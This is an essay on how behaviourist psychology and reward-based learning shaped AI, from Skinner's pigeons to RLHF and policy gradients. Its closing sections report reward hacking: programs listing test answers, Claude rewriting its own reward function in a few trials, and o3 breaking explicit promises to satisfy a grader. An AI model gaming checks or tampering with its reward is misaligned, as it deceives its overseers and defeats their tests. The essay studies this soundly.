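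This answer works well for models like Spaun, which can fail in ways that Young's diagrams could not, but less well for the general claim that the mind is a computer. Miłkowski himself calls that claim too abstract to predict almost anything about real brains, and prefers to see it as a research tradition that contains many competing theories. His version is also much easier to accept than Newell and Simon's, because it requires only that a brain process information, not that it manipulate symbols or be able to run any possible program. He uses "information" so broadly that it is present in every causal process. Few critics would deny that brains process information in this sense, and West and Travis's complaint about retreating to abstractions still applies to the claim.

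Their complaint does not apply to a model that makes risky numerical predictions, whatever its builders call its parts. Miłkowski also draws his standard for such models from outside the tradition of Newell and Simon. He faults Young's later account of how animals learn from rewards by comparing it with Rescorla and Wagner's formula and temporal-difference learning, both of which came out of research on conditioning.

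## Why AI researchers borrowed these ideas

Many early learning machines learned through reward and punishment, and Newell and Simon presented their theorem-proving program as psychology. The AI researchers of the 1950s could also have looked outside psychology for a theory of learning. Evolution improves animals without a teacher, and John Holland, who later taught Andrew Barto at the University of Michigan, designed algorithms that imitate it. Control engineers had theories of how a machine corrects its own course.

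Historians and participants have suggested at least five reasons: the researchers' training, their funders' interests, their instruments, the ease of turning certain ideas into programs, and the success of those programs. Unlike the others, success can explain why an idea lasted but not why researchers first borrowed it.

### Training and company

Richard Sutton is the best example of a researcher whose training led him to these ideas. He graduated from Stanford in 1978 with a degree in psychology, according to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM. He told Crair (2025), in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, that he felt this gave him a "secret weapon" in AI. He was reading animal experiments that engineers did not know and psychologists no longer found exciting, and he noticed that engineering had almost nothing like instrumental learning. In an interview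 for AIhub, he said he entered the field because of animal learning theory.

Sutton's psychology degree gave him ideas to use more than loyalty to the field. *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, a profile by the Alberta research institute Amii, reports that he found the field's thinking rigid and its practitioners resistant to new views. He took his doctorate in computer science.

In other cases, a researcher's academic training is a weaker guide to which ideas he borrowed. Frank Rosenblatt was a psychologist, but his perceptron needed a trainer who knew the right answer. Marvin Minsky took his doctorate in mathematics, yet his SNARC was much closer to Thorndike's theory. Minsky seems to have picked up his psychology from the people around him. He told Web of Stories that as a young student he hung around the psychologists in the basement of Harvard's Memorial Hall, where Skinner worked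 at one end and George Miller in the middle. Another of his recordings is titled *My friendship with BF Skinner* (2011). He told the Academy of Achievement that people put up with ideas that sounded "nutty" because he had proved some good theorems, though he added that mathematicians who go into psychology generally "screw up".

Chris Watkins, who later devised Q-learning, also came to AI with an interest in psychology, but in child development rather than animal learning. In a memoir on Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* page, he says that he spent 1982 to 1985 trying to formalise Jean Piaget's theories of how intelligence develops in children. He failed, and went to work on expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. He learned about Barto and Sutton's work only because he asked a question at a workshop. Widrow and Hoff, who were engineers with no training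 in animal learning, had found nearly the same formula as Rescorla and Wagner. A researcher's education makes some ideas easier to find, but researchers with other backgrounds can find them too.

### Who paid for the work

During the Second World War, Skinner tried to persuade the US government to let pigeons steer missiles. In *Pigeons in a Pelican*, he recalls that he began in the spring of 1940 with a pigeon harnessed to a moving hoist, which it steered towards a bull's-eye by turning its head. Officials rejected the idea twice. The food company General Mills then let him work on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis, and in June 1943 the government's Office of Scientific Research and Development awarded the company a modest contract.

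In the final design, a lens in the nose of the missile projected an image of the target onto a plate, and a pigeon trained with grain pecked at the image. Each peck jarred open air valves around the edge of the plate. A peck in the centre let in equal amounts of air on all sides, and the missile kept its course. If the target drifted to one side, the pigeon's pecks followed it, more air entered on one side, and the difference in pressure corrected the steering. The missile was to carry three pigeons so that two could override one that paused.

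In January 1944 the government office refused to extend the contract. Skinner appealed to a committee of leading scientists and brought a pigeon that had already been in its harness for 35 hours. It pecked perfectly, but the sight of it reminded the scientists how strange the proposal was, and they struggled not to laugh. The navy later revived the research under the name ORCON, short for "organic control", and published reports on it until 1953.

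Crair presents Project Pigeon as a forerunner of AI. The project shows how machine-like Skinner thought an animal's behaviour could be, but it is poor evidence that military money drew behaviourism into computing. Skinner's theory predated the contract, and his patrons mostly turned him down. The work did change his methods. He had to make a particular action happen at a particular moment, so he learned to control every condition he could instead of averaging over differences between birds. He traced his later teaching machines to this experience, but he didn't mention any computer that learns. The project's clearest contribution to computing was small. To record pecks electrically, the navy's engineers fitted a pigeon's beak with a gold electrode, and this work helped them develop a system that let radar operators report a spot on a screen by touching it.

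Military money had more effect at RAND, where Newell worked. *Simulating Systems Expertise*, a paper for the American Historical Association, describes experiments from 1952 to 1954 in which RAND's psychologists and programmers simulated an Air Force radar station under attack to see how its crew behaved. Herbert Simon later said that these experiments and his own research on organisations were the reason he and Newell were ready to see people as information processors.

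RAND also helped to spread the idea. According to SSRC's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, the Social Science Research Council appointed a committee in October 1957 to examine how researchers were using computers to simulate thinking. In 1958 the Ford Foundation funded a three-week summer school, and RAND provided rooms for it in Santa Monica. Newell, Simon and five other staff taught 20 social scientists to program and showed them simulations of complex thinking. In SSRC's *Simulating Cognition*, the historian Hunter Heyck compared what the staff and students published before and after the school. About half carried on much as before, but nearly half, counting the staff, changed direction. The psychologist Robert Abelson, for example, had worked on the statistics of measurement, and by 1961 he was running a project to simulate elections and belief systems. Heyck concedes that the participants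 had applied because the subject already interested them, so some would probably have taken it up anyway.

Funding did not always change researchers' views. From about 1961, Simon and two colleagues at Carnegie had a grant from the National Institute of Mental Health for computer simulation. The grant lasted 20 years and covered the whole cognitive side of their department. The three told younger colleagues that information processing was the future. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* reproduces a letter in which Simon recalled that most of these younger colleagues "felt pushed" and stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared.

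The Air Force grant that supported Barto from 1977, and Sutton from about a year later, was different because it came with almost no conditions. Klopf had persuaded the Air Force to pay for a test of his theory that neurons seek pleasure. Sutton had come across Klopf's work in the library at Stanford and written to him. In Communications of the ACM, Barto recalls that the researchers owed the Air Force only annual reports and a final report. He had no teaching duties for five years and felt no pressure even to publish. He doubts that anything except money for basic research could have supported a project so far outside the mainstream. This is a believable account of why the revival happened in Massachusetts, though Barto was writing in defence of federal funding. The central formula did not depend on the grant, since Ian Witten, who had no part in the project, published a simple version of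 temporal-difference learning in the year the grant began.

In *The Closed World* (1996), the best-known general account of military influence, the historian Paul Edwards argued that Cold War plans for centralised command and control shaped both the computer and the psychology that compared minds with it. The radar experiments at RAND fit his argument very well, since the people in them took in signals, classified them and passed on the results, as a computer might. But the armed forces also paid for Skinner's pigeons and Klopf's hedonistic neurons, neither of which much resembles a centralised command system. Because the armed forces supported several rival ideas, their money can explain why research as a whole grew, but not why one of the ideas did better than the others.

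### Tools that become theories

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has proposed that scientists often get their theories from their instruments. In *From Tools to Theories* (1991), he argues that a tool scientists use every day suggests new ideas about what they study, and that other scientists accept those ideas more readily if they use the tool too. His main evidence comes from statistics.

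In 1954 Wilson Tanner and John Swets proposed that a listener decides whether a sound is present. On the older view, the listener notices any sound loud enough to pass a fixed threshold. When a father listening for his baby at night hears something faint, he has to choose between the risk of getting up for nothing and the risk of ignoring a real cry. If the baby is ill, he will get up for fainter sounds, although his hearing has not improved. Statisticians who follow Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson choose between two hypotheses in the same way, and psychologists were then adopting a version of their methods. By 1955, more than 80 per cent of experimental articles in leading psychology journals used statistical inference to support their conclusions.

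New data did not prompt signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets admitted seemed inconsistent with much of the existing evidence. The mathematics was not new either, because Louis Thurstone had published an equivalent model of perception in 1927. But Thurstone never thought of the perceiver as someone who weighs the consequences of two kinds of error. Gigerenzer argues that this was because psychologists did not yet routinely use statistics of that kind.

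The reception of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, supports the second half of the thesis. In the 1940s he described the mind as an "intuitive statistician" that calculates correlations. Experimental psychologists rejected the idea. They did not use correlations much, since these were the method of a rival group who studied differences between people, and one experimental psychologist wrote in 1955 that "correlation is an instrument of the devil". In 1967, by contrast, Harold Kelley proposed that ordinary people work out causes by a rough version of analysis of variance, a test that about 70 per cent of experimental articles used by then. Other researchers cited his theory more than 900 times in a decade.

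Gigerenzer and Goldstein apply the same argument to the computer. Simon learned to program an IBM 701 in the summer of 1954, and later that summer he began to think of both people and computers as systems that manipulate symbols. The computer's limits also shaped his psychological theories. He wrote of one program, which modelled memorising, that because computers do one thing at a time, it was "natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings".

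Other psychologists were slow to follow, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein think this was because few of them were comfortable using computers. The two read the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which George Miller had helped to found, and discovered that as late as 1969 it had run no simulations of thinking. The center did own a computer, but in an average week in 1965–66, debugging and maintenance took up 56 of the 83 hours it was in use. In their account, psychologists widely accepted the computer model only after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s.

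Simon mostly liked an earlier version of this argument but thought it one-sided. He replied that only people who were already wondering how to describe human beings as information processors could have seen the computer that way. He had a good claim to be one of them, because as a young man he had studied budget decisions in Milwaukee's recreation department, where managers made small changes to last year's figures instead of calculating the best use of their money. He therefore had a theory of people following simple procedures before he had a machine that did so. Minsky and John McCarthy had access to the same kind of machine, but Simon recalled that they organised their programs around formal logic rather than rules of thumb.

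The dates are also a problem for the thesis. In 1960 Miller and two colleagues published *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, which many psychologists took as the founding statement of the new approach. Simon estimated that the number of researchers at Carnegie who worked on information processing doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, and the first Apple computers went on sale only in 1976 and 1977. Heyck's counts of articles in *Psychological Review* fit the thesis better. The share that used models of any kind rose from 18 per cent in 1960 to 31 per cent about a decade later and roughly two-thirds by the 1980s. Personal computers came too late to have started the movement, but they probably helped to make it routine once it had succeeded.

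Ideas have also passed from people to machines. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables so that 70 or 80 unskilled workers only had to add and subtract. Charles Babbage cited this division of labour when he designed machines to replace such workers. Newell and Simon unknowingly repeated Prony's arrangement when they first tried out the Logic Theorist. They had no running program yet, so Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students each played the part of one subroutine. Stephanie Dick's *Of Models and Machines* (2015) describes how, to get the program to run on RAND's computer, its makers had to invent ways of managing memory that had little to do with how people do logic. Newell and colleagues then offered this program, a human procedure altered to suit the machine, as a theory of human beings.

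In 1991 Gigerenzer limited the idea that theories begin as tools to a particular group of theories about cognition. In a later article, *How to Explain Behavior?*, he treats it as one of three frameworks that emerged after the cognitive revolution. He and Thomas Sturm also warn that scientists may come to favour theories because they match the tools that were supposed to test them neutrally.

His thesis is about what psychologists took from their instruments, so it cannot explain why the builders of SNARC or the mechanical rat turned to conditioning. It is more useful for explaining the dopamine research. Neuroscientists who already knew temporal-difference learning as an algorithm recognised it in recordings from monkeys, much as Tanner and Swets had come to see the listener as a statistician.

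### What a program can use

Behaviourism may also have appealed to programmers because it already described learning in numbers. A learning program needs numbers for its input, its output and how well it did. Behaviourists recorded all three when they noted which light was on, how often the rat pressed the lever and how many pellets it received. A programmer could implement Bush and Mosteller's 1951 rule almost unchanged, but would first have had to decide how to quantify Freudian concepts such as the repressed wish.

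This explains why it was easy to borrow from behaviourists, but ease did not decide what researchers borrowed. Simon said that the program he and Newell wrote owed much to Otto Selz and Karl Duncker, two German psychologists of the early twentieth century who studied how people solve problems. Duncker asked his subjects to think aloud and described how they reformulated a problem step by step until they solved it. He left no equations or scores, so Newell and Simon had to turn this kind of description into explicit rules themselves, and they thought it worth the trouble. Behaviourism was also not the only source of ideas that were easy to program, since logic was already in a form that suited computers.

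Behaviourism also suited computers less well than it first appears, because its theories used numbers for responses and rewards but didn't explain how an animal perceives a stimulus. In a 1964 experiment that Crair describes, researchers showed pigeons a series of photographs and gave them food for pecking at those with a person in them. The pigeons soon learned to pick out the right pictures, even when the person was partly hidden. Crair rightly takes this as a sign that a learner can acquire categories without explicit rules. But the pigeons already had a visual system that had evolved over millions of years, while a computer given the same rewards in 1964 would have received only a grid of light and dark points. The experiment showed that an animal could learn to recognise people in photographs, but it didn't explain how a machine could do the same.

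Barto and Sutton's group wanted to win over other engineers. Barto says that they studied the links between reinforcement learning and the mathematics of optimal control partly to "speak the language" of established fields. Reinforcement learning's origins in animal psychology, which had attracted Sutton, were evidently not enough to convince control engineers.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever more computing power had beaten methods into which researchers had built their own knowledge. In chess, for example, programs designed around a human understanding of the game lost to programs that searched through enormous numbers of moves. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because building in knowledge always helps at first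 and satisfies the researcher.

Sutton's essay names two methods that improve with computing power, learning and search. Crair summarises its lesson as the triumph of simple associative learning, the kind that pigeons do, over attempts to imitate human intelligence, but this leaves out search, which was the speciality of Newell and Simon. The chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, owed little to either school of psychology. One of its programmers said that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way" and relied on sheer speed of calculation. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017, is a better example for Crair, although it also used search. It started with no human games to copy, and its only reward was +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing. Within 40 days it played better than any person.

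The survival of Sutton's methods cannot explain why he borrowed from animal psychology in the late 1970s, because computers were then too slow to show how far those methods would go. Other researchers rarely cited his papers with Barto for years, and then cited them much more often once reinforcement learning came into wide use. Methods without roots in psychology also survived. Backpropagation, for example, came from calculus and is now part of nearly every large AI system.

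Explaining a method's survival by its suitability for increasingly powerful computers can also be circular, a problem Leo Postman found in the law of effect. If the only evidence that a method suits these computers is that researchers still use it, its suitability cannot explain why they use it. Researchers can avoid this circularity by training the same method with different amounts of computing and measuring how much it improves. A method can also survive because it is convenient. Simon, who was somewhat sceptical of neural networks, thought they owed much of their popularity in the 1980s to programs that researchers could carry from one computer to another on a disk.

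The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to Sutton's essay the month it came out. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he pointed out that people had built a good deal of knowledge into the networks that were winning at computer vision, including the assumption that an object remains the same object when it moves to another part of the picture. This is a fair point about the networks of the time, but it concerns how much knowledge a method needs and does not challenge the value of computing power.

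Many engineers took Sutton's essay as an argument for training bigger language models, but in 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in the episode *Richard Sutton*, that large language models were a dead end. According to the host, Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argues that these models cannot learn on the job, so no amount of extra computing will be enough, and that a system that learns continually, as animals do, will eventually replace them. In a paper that April, Sutton and David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo Zero, wrote that powerful agents should have "their own stream of experience" and depend less on what people have written. On this view, training on text from the internet is another way of building in human knowledge.

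Patel defended the idea that language models could provide a foundation for such learning. In his essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly replied that animals do not learn everything from experience either. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has prepared its brain. He suggested that training on text gives a language model a crude substitute for evolution. Recent practice favours Patel and Karpathy so far. OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R1 are language models that were then trained extensively with reinforcement learning, and models of this kind have kept improving quickly since Sutton's interview. That doesn't settle whether a system that never stopped learning would overtake them.

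Sutton told Mitchell in *Machine Learning* that language models were a total victory for connectionist methods over symbolic ones, and that language was where he had least expected it. But he complained that such networks find a way to fit their training data that doesn't help them learn the next thing, and that they tend to lose old knowledge when they take in new.

### Different reasons at different times

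In the 1950s, AI borrowed from behaviourism and information-processing psychology for different reasons. Reinforcement was the leading theory of learning in American psychology, and it included quantities that a machine could use, so anyone who wanted to build a learning machine was likely to encounter it and find it convenient. That explains SNARC and Oettinger's program well enough. The information-processing view depended on more: a new instrument, people who had already studied decisions in organisations, and a group of wealthy patrons. Heyck links these conditions to the growth of large organisations, which supplied the problems, money and tools for a style of social science that treated everything from a firm to a mind as a system with parts and functions. This style was at its height between 1955 and 1970. Margaret Boden's history *Mind as Machine* (2006) puts more weight on the ideas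 themselves and on the number of disciplines that contributed them. Her approach is better at explaining what Newell and Simon thought, while Heyck's is better at explaining why they soon had such a large potential audience.

The revival of reinforcement learning around 1980 depended on very few people. Klopf had a complaint and access to Air Force money, Sutton knew the animal experiments, and Barto had time to read. Training and patronage explain the revival better than broad historical forces do, because computers were no longer a novelty, conditioning had gone out of fashion in psychology, and nobody had yet produced a spectacular result.

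The best explanation for the use of these ideas today is that researchers kept the methods that worked. A company that trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning does so because it works, and its engineers can learn the method from Sutton and Barto's textbook without reading Thorndike. Engineers now largely get these ideas from earlier engineering work rather than from psychology. In Communications of the ACM, Sutton and Barto both accept that reinforcement learning can be seen simply as a collection of tools.

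Historians could test these judgements further. If the Social Science Research Council kept the applications for its 1958 summer school, they could compare the later careers of the people it accepted with those of similar applicants it rejected. A large difference would support patronage as an explanation, while a small one would suggest that the school mostly attracted people already heading for such careers. Dated letters and notebooks could also show whether a researcher had an idea before or after the money or the machine arrived. The timing of Simon's work in Milwaukee, for example, counts against a purely instrumental explanation.

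Citations and vocabulary offer another test. In *Ninety Years of Mental Metaphors*, Gentner and Grudin collected the metaphors for the mind in *Psychological Review* from the 1890s onwards. They found that early psychologists mostly described the mind as a space or a living being, and that such descriptions later declined. Researchers could similarly trace "reward" and "reinforcement" through AI papers and record what each paper cites. If training drove the revival, references to animal experiments should be common in papers by the few people who had studied psychology and rare in the rest. If the psychology itself persuaded engineers, those references should have spread along with the algorithms. If success was the main cause, citations should jump after demonstrations such as the backgammon program of 1992 and AlphaGo, and newcomers should cite those programs rather than animal experiments.

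## Learning as the pursuit of reward

Richard Sutton accepts that people can treat reinforcement learning as a set of tools, but he has also claimed much more for it. In 2004 he proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of the total reward an agent can expect to receive over time. The reward at each moment is a single number.

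Suppose a woman wants to learn the piano without annoying her neighbours. A designer could combine these aims into one reward by giving one point for each hour of practice and taking away five for each complaint. If three extra hours in the evening have a 50% chance of causing a complaint, they are worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 points on average, so a program maximising this reward would practise.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what goals have to be like for Sutton's claim to hold, without confirming or refuting the claim itself. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that these conditions exclude some goals that people seem to have. A man may be unable to choose between a job abroad and staying near his elderly father. If he thought the two options exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would settle the matter, but often it doesn't. He ranks neither option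 above the other and doesn't rank them as equal, which is impossible if each option is scored with a single number. A similar problem arises with a doctor who would not give up a patient's life for any amount of money. If a life is worth a million points and a pound is worth one, a program that maximises points will give up the life for a million and one pounds. The hypothesis is about all goals, including those like these that an engineer can avoid.

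### Is reward enough?

Sutton and three other researchers also made a bolder claim, about abilities rather than goals, in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities of an intelligent agent can all arise because they help the agent get more reward.

Silver and colleagues start from John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. They argue that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals, and that the world is so complicated that even a simple goal takes many abilities to achieve. A squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Almost any goal could require such a range of abilities. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble it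 collected might need to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. Silver and colleagues claim that language would appear even if the reward were for something else, which is a stronger claim than that a designer could produce language by rewarding grammatical sentences.

This part of the argument describes what a successful agent could do. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful learner in a rich environment would acquire these abilities by trial and error, though they don't guarantee how much experience it would need. Their best example is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero with the same kind of reward. It learned openings, tactics and endgames together, which earlier programmers had treated as separate problems.

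An agent that gets the most reward has, almost by definition, whatever abilities this takes. The conjecture about learning could be false, however, and squirrels are a difficult case for it. They would eat better if they could talk or build machines to harvest nuts, but they have gone hungry for millions of years without gaining either ability. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that every agent has limited capacity, which could explain this. But if a squirrel needs a different brain to learn to talk, the design of the learner matters as well as the reward.

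In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) criticised another of their examples, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, which they had written would learn to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov replied that it might instead get rid of the children, and that nobody could let it discover by trial and error that killing is wrong. This is a strong objection to building the robot but a weaker one to the hypothesis, since a robot that did this would also need perception and planning.

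Glukhov's examples from economics are a stronger objection. Most innovators gain little from their innovations, and typical criminals earn less over their lives than they could have earned honestly. A defender of reward can say that innovators also value their calling, but Glukhov notes that we then cannot say what they are maximising. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to representing reward as a single number. A total of 7 might mean seven hours of practice and no complaints from the neighbours, or twelve hours and one complaint, and a learner that receives only the total cannot tell which. If the neighbours then become less tolerant, the learner has to learn again from new totals.

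### How a reward changes a program

Silver and colleagues left open how an agent should maximise reward. Temporal-difference learning works through predictions of reward. Policy-gradient methods, which engineers use for most chatbots, directly change the probabilities of a program's actions. Ronald Williams, who had helped to popularise backpropagation, published the basic rule in 1992:

$$ \Delta\theta = \alpha \, (r - b) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a) $$

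Here θ (theta) stands for the program's weights, π(a) is the probability the program gave to the action it took, r is the reward, α is the learning rate, and the baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward. The last factor, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The change in the weights is the learning rate, times how much better than usual the result was, times that direction.

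Suppose a program can answer a greeting with A or B and keeps a score h for each. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$ \pi(A) = \frac{e^{h_A}}{e^{h_A} + e^{h_B}} $$

Both scores start at 0, so each response has a probability of 0.5. The program happens to choose A and receives a reward of 1. For this formula, the gradient of A's log-probability is 1 − π(A) = 0.5 with respect to A's score and −π(B) = −0.5 with respect to B's. With a learning rate of 1 and a baseline of 0, A's score rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5. The probability of A is now 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A second reward for A would raise this probability only to about 0.82, because the gradient shrinks as the response becomes more likely. Bush and Mosteller's 1951 rule also had diminishing gains.

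The logarithm corrects for habit. A program that says A nine times out of ten gets nine times as many chances to be rewarded for A as for B. The gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so each update for a common action is correspondingly smaller. Averaged over the program's choices, the two effects cancel:

$$ \sum_a \pi(a) \, r(a) \, \frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = \sum_a r(a) \, \nabla \pi(a) = \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) \, r(a) $$

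The expression on the right is the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. A baseline that is the same for every action leaves this direction unchanged, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so their changes add up to 0. The baseline makes learning less erratic, however. If people rate every greeting between 8 and 9 out of 10, a program without a baseline strengthens whichever greeting it uses. With a baseline of 8.5, it strengthens a greeting rated 9 and weakens one rated 8.

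Williams justified his rule with calculus but named it REINFORCE, a word from the behaviourists' vocabulary. The name is also an acronym, and its last two letters stand for "characteristic eligibility". Klopf had used "eligible" for synapses that were open to change.

### Rewarding a language model

For a language model, an action is the choice of the next word or piece of a word. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each piece, and a single reward can adjust the weights through every term. If a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the reward makes the detour more likely too. Turing's pleasure signal of 1948 similarly treated all recent choices alike.

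In RLHF, people say which of two answers they prefer. Engineers use many such judgements to train a reward model, a second network that gives an answer a score. They usually train it so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. A difference of 1 means they will prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, by the same formula as in the greeting example. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a refined version of Williams's rule changes the chatbot's weights.

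The reward model only imitates human judgement, so training can lead a chatbot to write text that the reward model scores highly for no good reason. Engineers therefore limit how far training moves the chatbot from its starting point. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) gives "bean bean bean bean bean" as an example of what a chatbot might write without this limit.

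When a computer can check an answer, engineers can reward a program for code that passes its tests, or for the right final answer to a mathematics problem, without a model of people's preferences. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, had the model write several answers to each problem and subtracted their average reward from the reward for each one. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. (DeepSeek also adjusted these figures for how widely the rewards varied.) If all eight are right, every difference is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, much as a rabbit learns nothing from a puff of air it fully predicts.

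Developers of current language models generally combine these methods. After first training a model on text, they have it imitate good answers and then apply reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the leading laboratories are still greatly expanding the reinforcement learning stage and train especially heavily on coding.

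### Is reinforcement learning behaviourist?

Silver and colleagues trace the idea that people use language to gain reward back to Skinner, but they say reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism "in allowing an agent to construct and use internal state". Glukhov disagrees. He matches the stimuli of behaviourism with the states of reinforcement learning, its responses with actions, and its reinforcers and punishers with rewards. He adds that even Skinner did not deny that animals have internal states. Skinner wrote that an organism behaves as it does "because of its current structure", but thought its history was more useful to study.

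Glukhov is right about Skinner, but his table of equivalents oversimplifies. A stimulus is what reaches the senses, whereas a state is meant to include everything relevant to what happens next. A nurse who hears a patient's alarm for the third time in an hour receives the same stimulus as the first time but is in a different state. A reward also differs from a reinforcer. Skinner identified reinforcers by their effect on behaviour, but a reward is still a reward if the program learns nothing from it.

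Sutton and Barto, and the neuroscientist Read Montague, stress that the agents have internal states, values that predict reward and sometimes models of their surroundings, none of which Skinner would have accepted as an explanation. This is true of many of the programs. But Silver and colleagues define an agent only as something that chooses each action on the basis of its past observations and actions, and they explicitly leave out what is inside it. Skinner could have accepted that definition. The reinforcement learning problem is therefore close to behaviourism, even when the programs that solve it are not.

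### Tolman's rats

Edward Tolman's experiments on rats help separate the behaviourist programs from the others. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points, once a day. Rats that found food at the end every day made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found food improved only slightly. A third group first found food on the eleventh day. The next day, these rats made about as few errors as those that had been fed all along. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the layout without any reward, but had had no reason to hurry to the end. Psychologists call this latent learning.

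A simple temporal-difference learner could not do this. If its values start at 0, it makes no prediction errors until it finds food, so it learns nothing from ten days of wandering. After that, value passes back by only one choice on each run, so at one run a day it would take two weeks to reach the start of the maze. Eligibility traces would speed this up by giving credit to the whole route at once, but the learner would also strengthen any wrong turnings it took.

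Researchers call this kind of learner model-free. A model-based learner also records what each action leads to, for instance that turning left at the third junction leads to the fourth and turning right leads to a dead end. It needs no reward to learn this. Once it finds food, it can work backwards through its record and calculate the value of every choice before it takes another step. In 1990 Sutton published Dyna, a model-based program that learns from each real step and then from simulated steps drawn from its record.

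Behaviourists replied to Tolman that leaving the maze might be a small reward in itself, which would explain why the unfed rats improved at all. They also argued that food might raise the animal's incentive at once without changing its habits, and Hull's later formula had a term for incentive. These answers let behaviourists keep the theory, but they made it hard to find any learning that the theory could not explain by a hidden reward.

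A later experiment is harder to explain this way. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, fed some of the rats the same pellets and made those rats ill afterwards. When the lever returned, these rats pressed it less than the others, even though pressing no longer produced pellets and had never been followed by illness. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had learned about the pellets. Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing regardless, so the same animal seems able to learn in both ways.

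Model-free reinforcement learning has much in common with psychological behaviourism, because the learner acts on tendencies formed by past rewards. Model-based learning relies on an internal map, which the behaviourism of Watson or Skinner did not allow, but model-based learning is compatible with the methodological behaviourism that Tolman practised.

### Does a program want its reward?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the mathematics doesn't imply that the learner wants reward, even though the word suggests it. He defends the argument in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*.

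In Williams's rule, reward is a number that multiplies the change in the weights, and the program usually never receives it as an input. Turner suggested replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward strengthens whatever processes in the program led to it. Similarly, a boy whose parents praise him for tidying the kitchen may grow up to want a tidy kitchen rather than praise, and clean his own when nobody is there to praise him. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead.

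Turner distinguishes two kinds of cheating that people call "reward hacking". A program that has to write a function may instead list the answers that the tests expect, or it may change the number that records its reward. Turner says that nearly all the cheating so far has been of the first kind. In an experiment at Anthropic, researchers gradually led Claude towards chances to rewrite its own reward function, and by Turner's count it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

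He has withdrawn one of his original arguments, that a program could not learn to value reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward was. A language model has already learned about reward from text before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen its existing thoughts about reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not spontaneously produce the strong form, in which the program tampers with the reward itself.

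Some of his readers doubt that the distinction matters much, because a program in everyday use generally has no reward number to overwrite, and one that games its instructions causes much the same trouble whatever its goal. This is fair for users, but the distinction matters more to developers, who would need to guard the reward mechanism itself against a program whose goal was to change the number.

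The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes a deeper objection from one contributor. Suppose the left of two levers gives a reward, and engineers use Williams's rule to train a simple network to choose it. If training then stops and the levers swap, the network keeps choosing left. But if engineers train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, in a setting where the levers sometimes swap, it can learn to respond to the swaps. After perhaps five failures, it switches to the other lever, even though its weights have not changed. A model-free rule can therefore produce a network that tracks where the reward is, so knowing the training rule is not enough to predict what the trained network will pursue.

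Answering Turner's question therefore requires experiments, and Højmark and colleagues devised one. They took versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an OpenAI automatic grader that rewards finishing a task by any means and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

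| Stage of training | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards completion | Broke it after reading that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model followed whatever it had read about the grader, against the stated wishes of the company's leaders. A similar trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests in which the grader and another authority, such as users, differed over harmless style choices, like which quotation marks to use. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model care about what its grader rewards, as Turner came to think possible. The finding doesn't contradict his narrower prediction, because the model was not tampering with anything. Højmark and colleagues don't try to establish whether the model sought the grader's approval for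 its own sake or as a means to something else.

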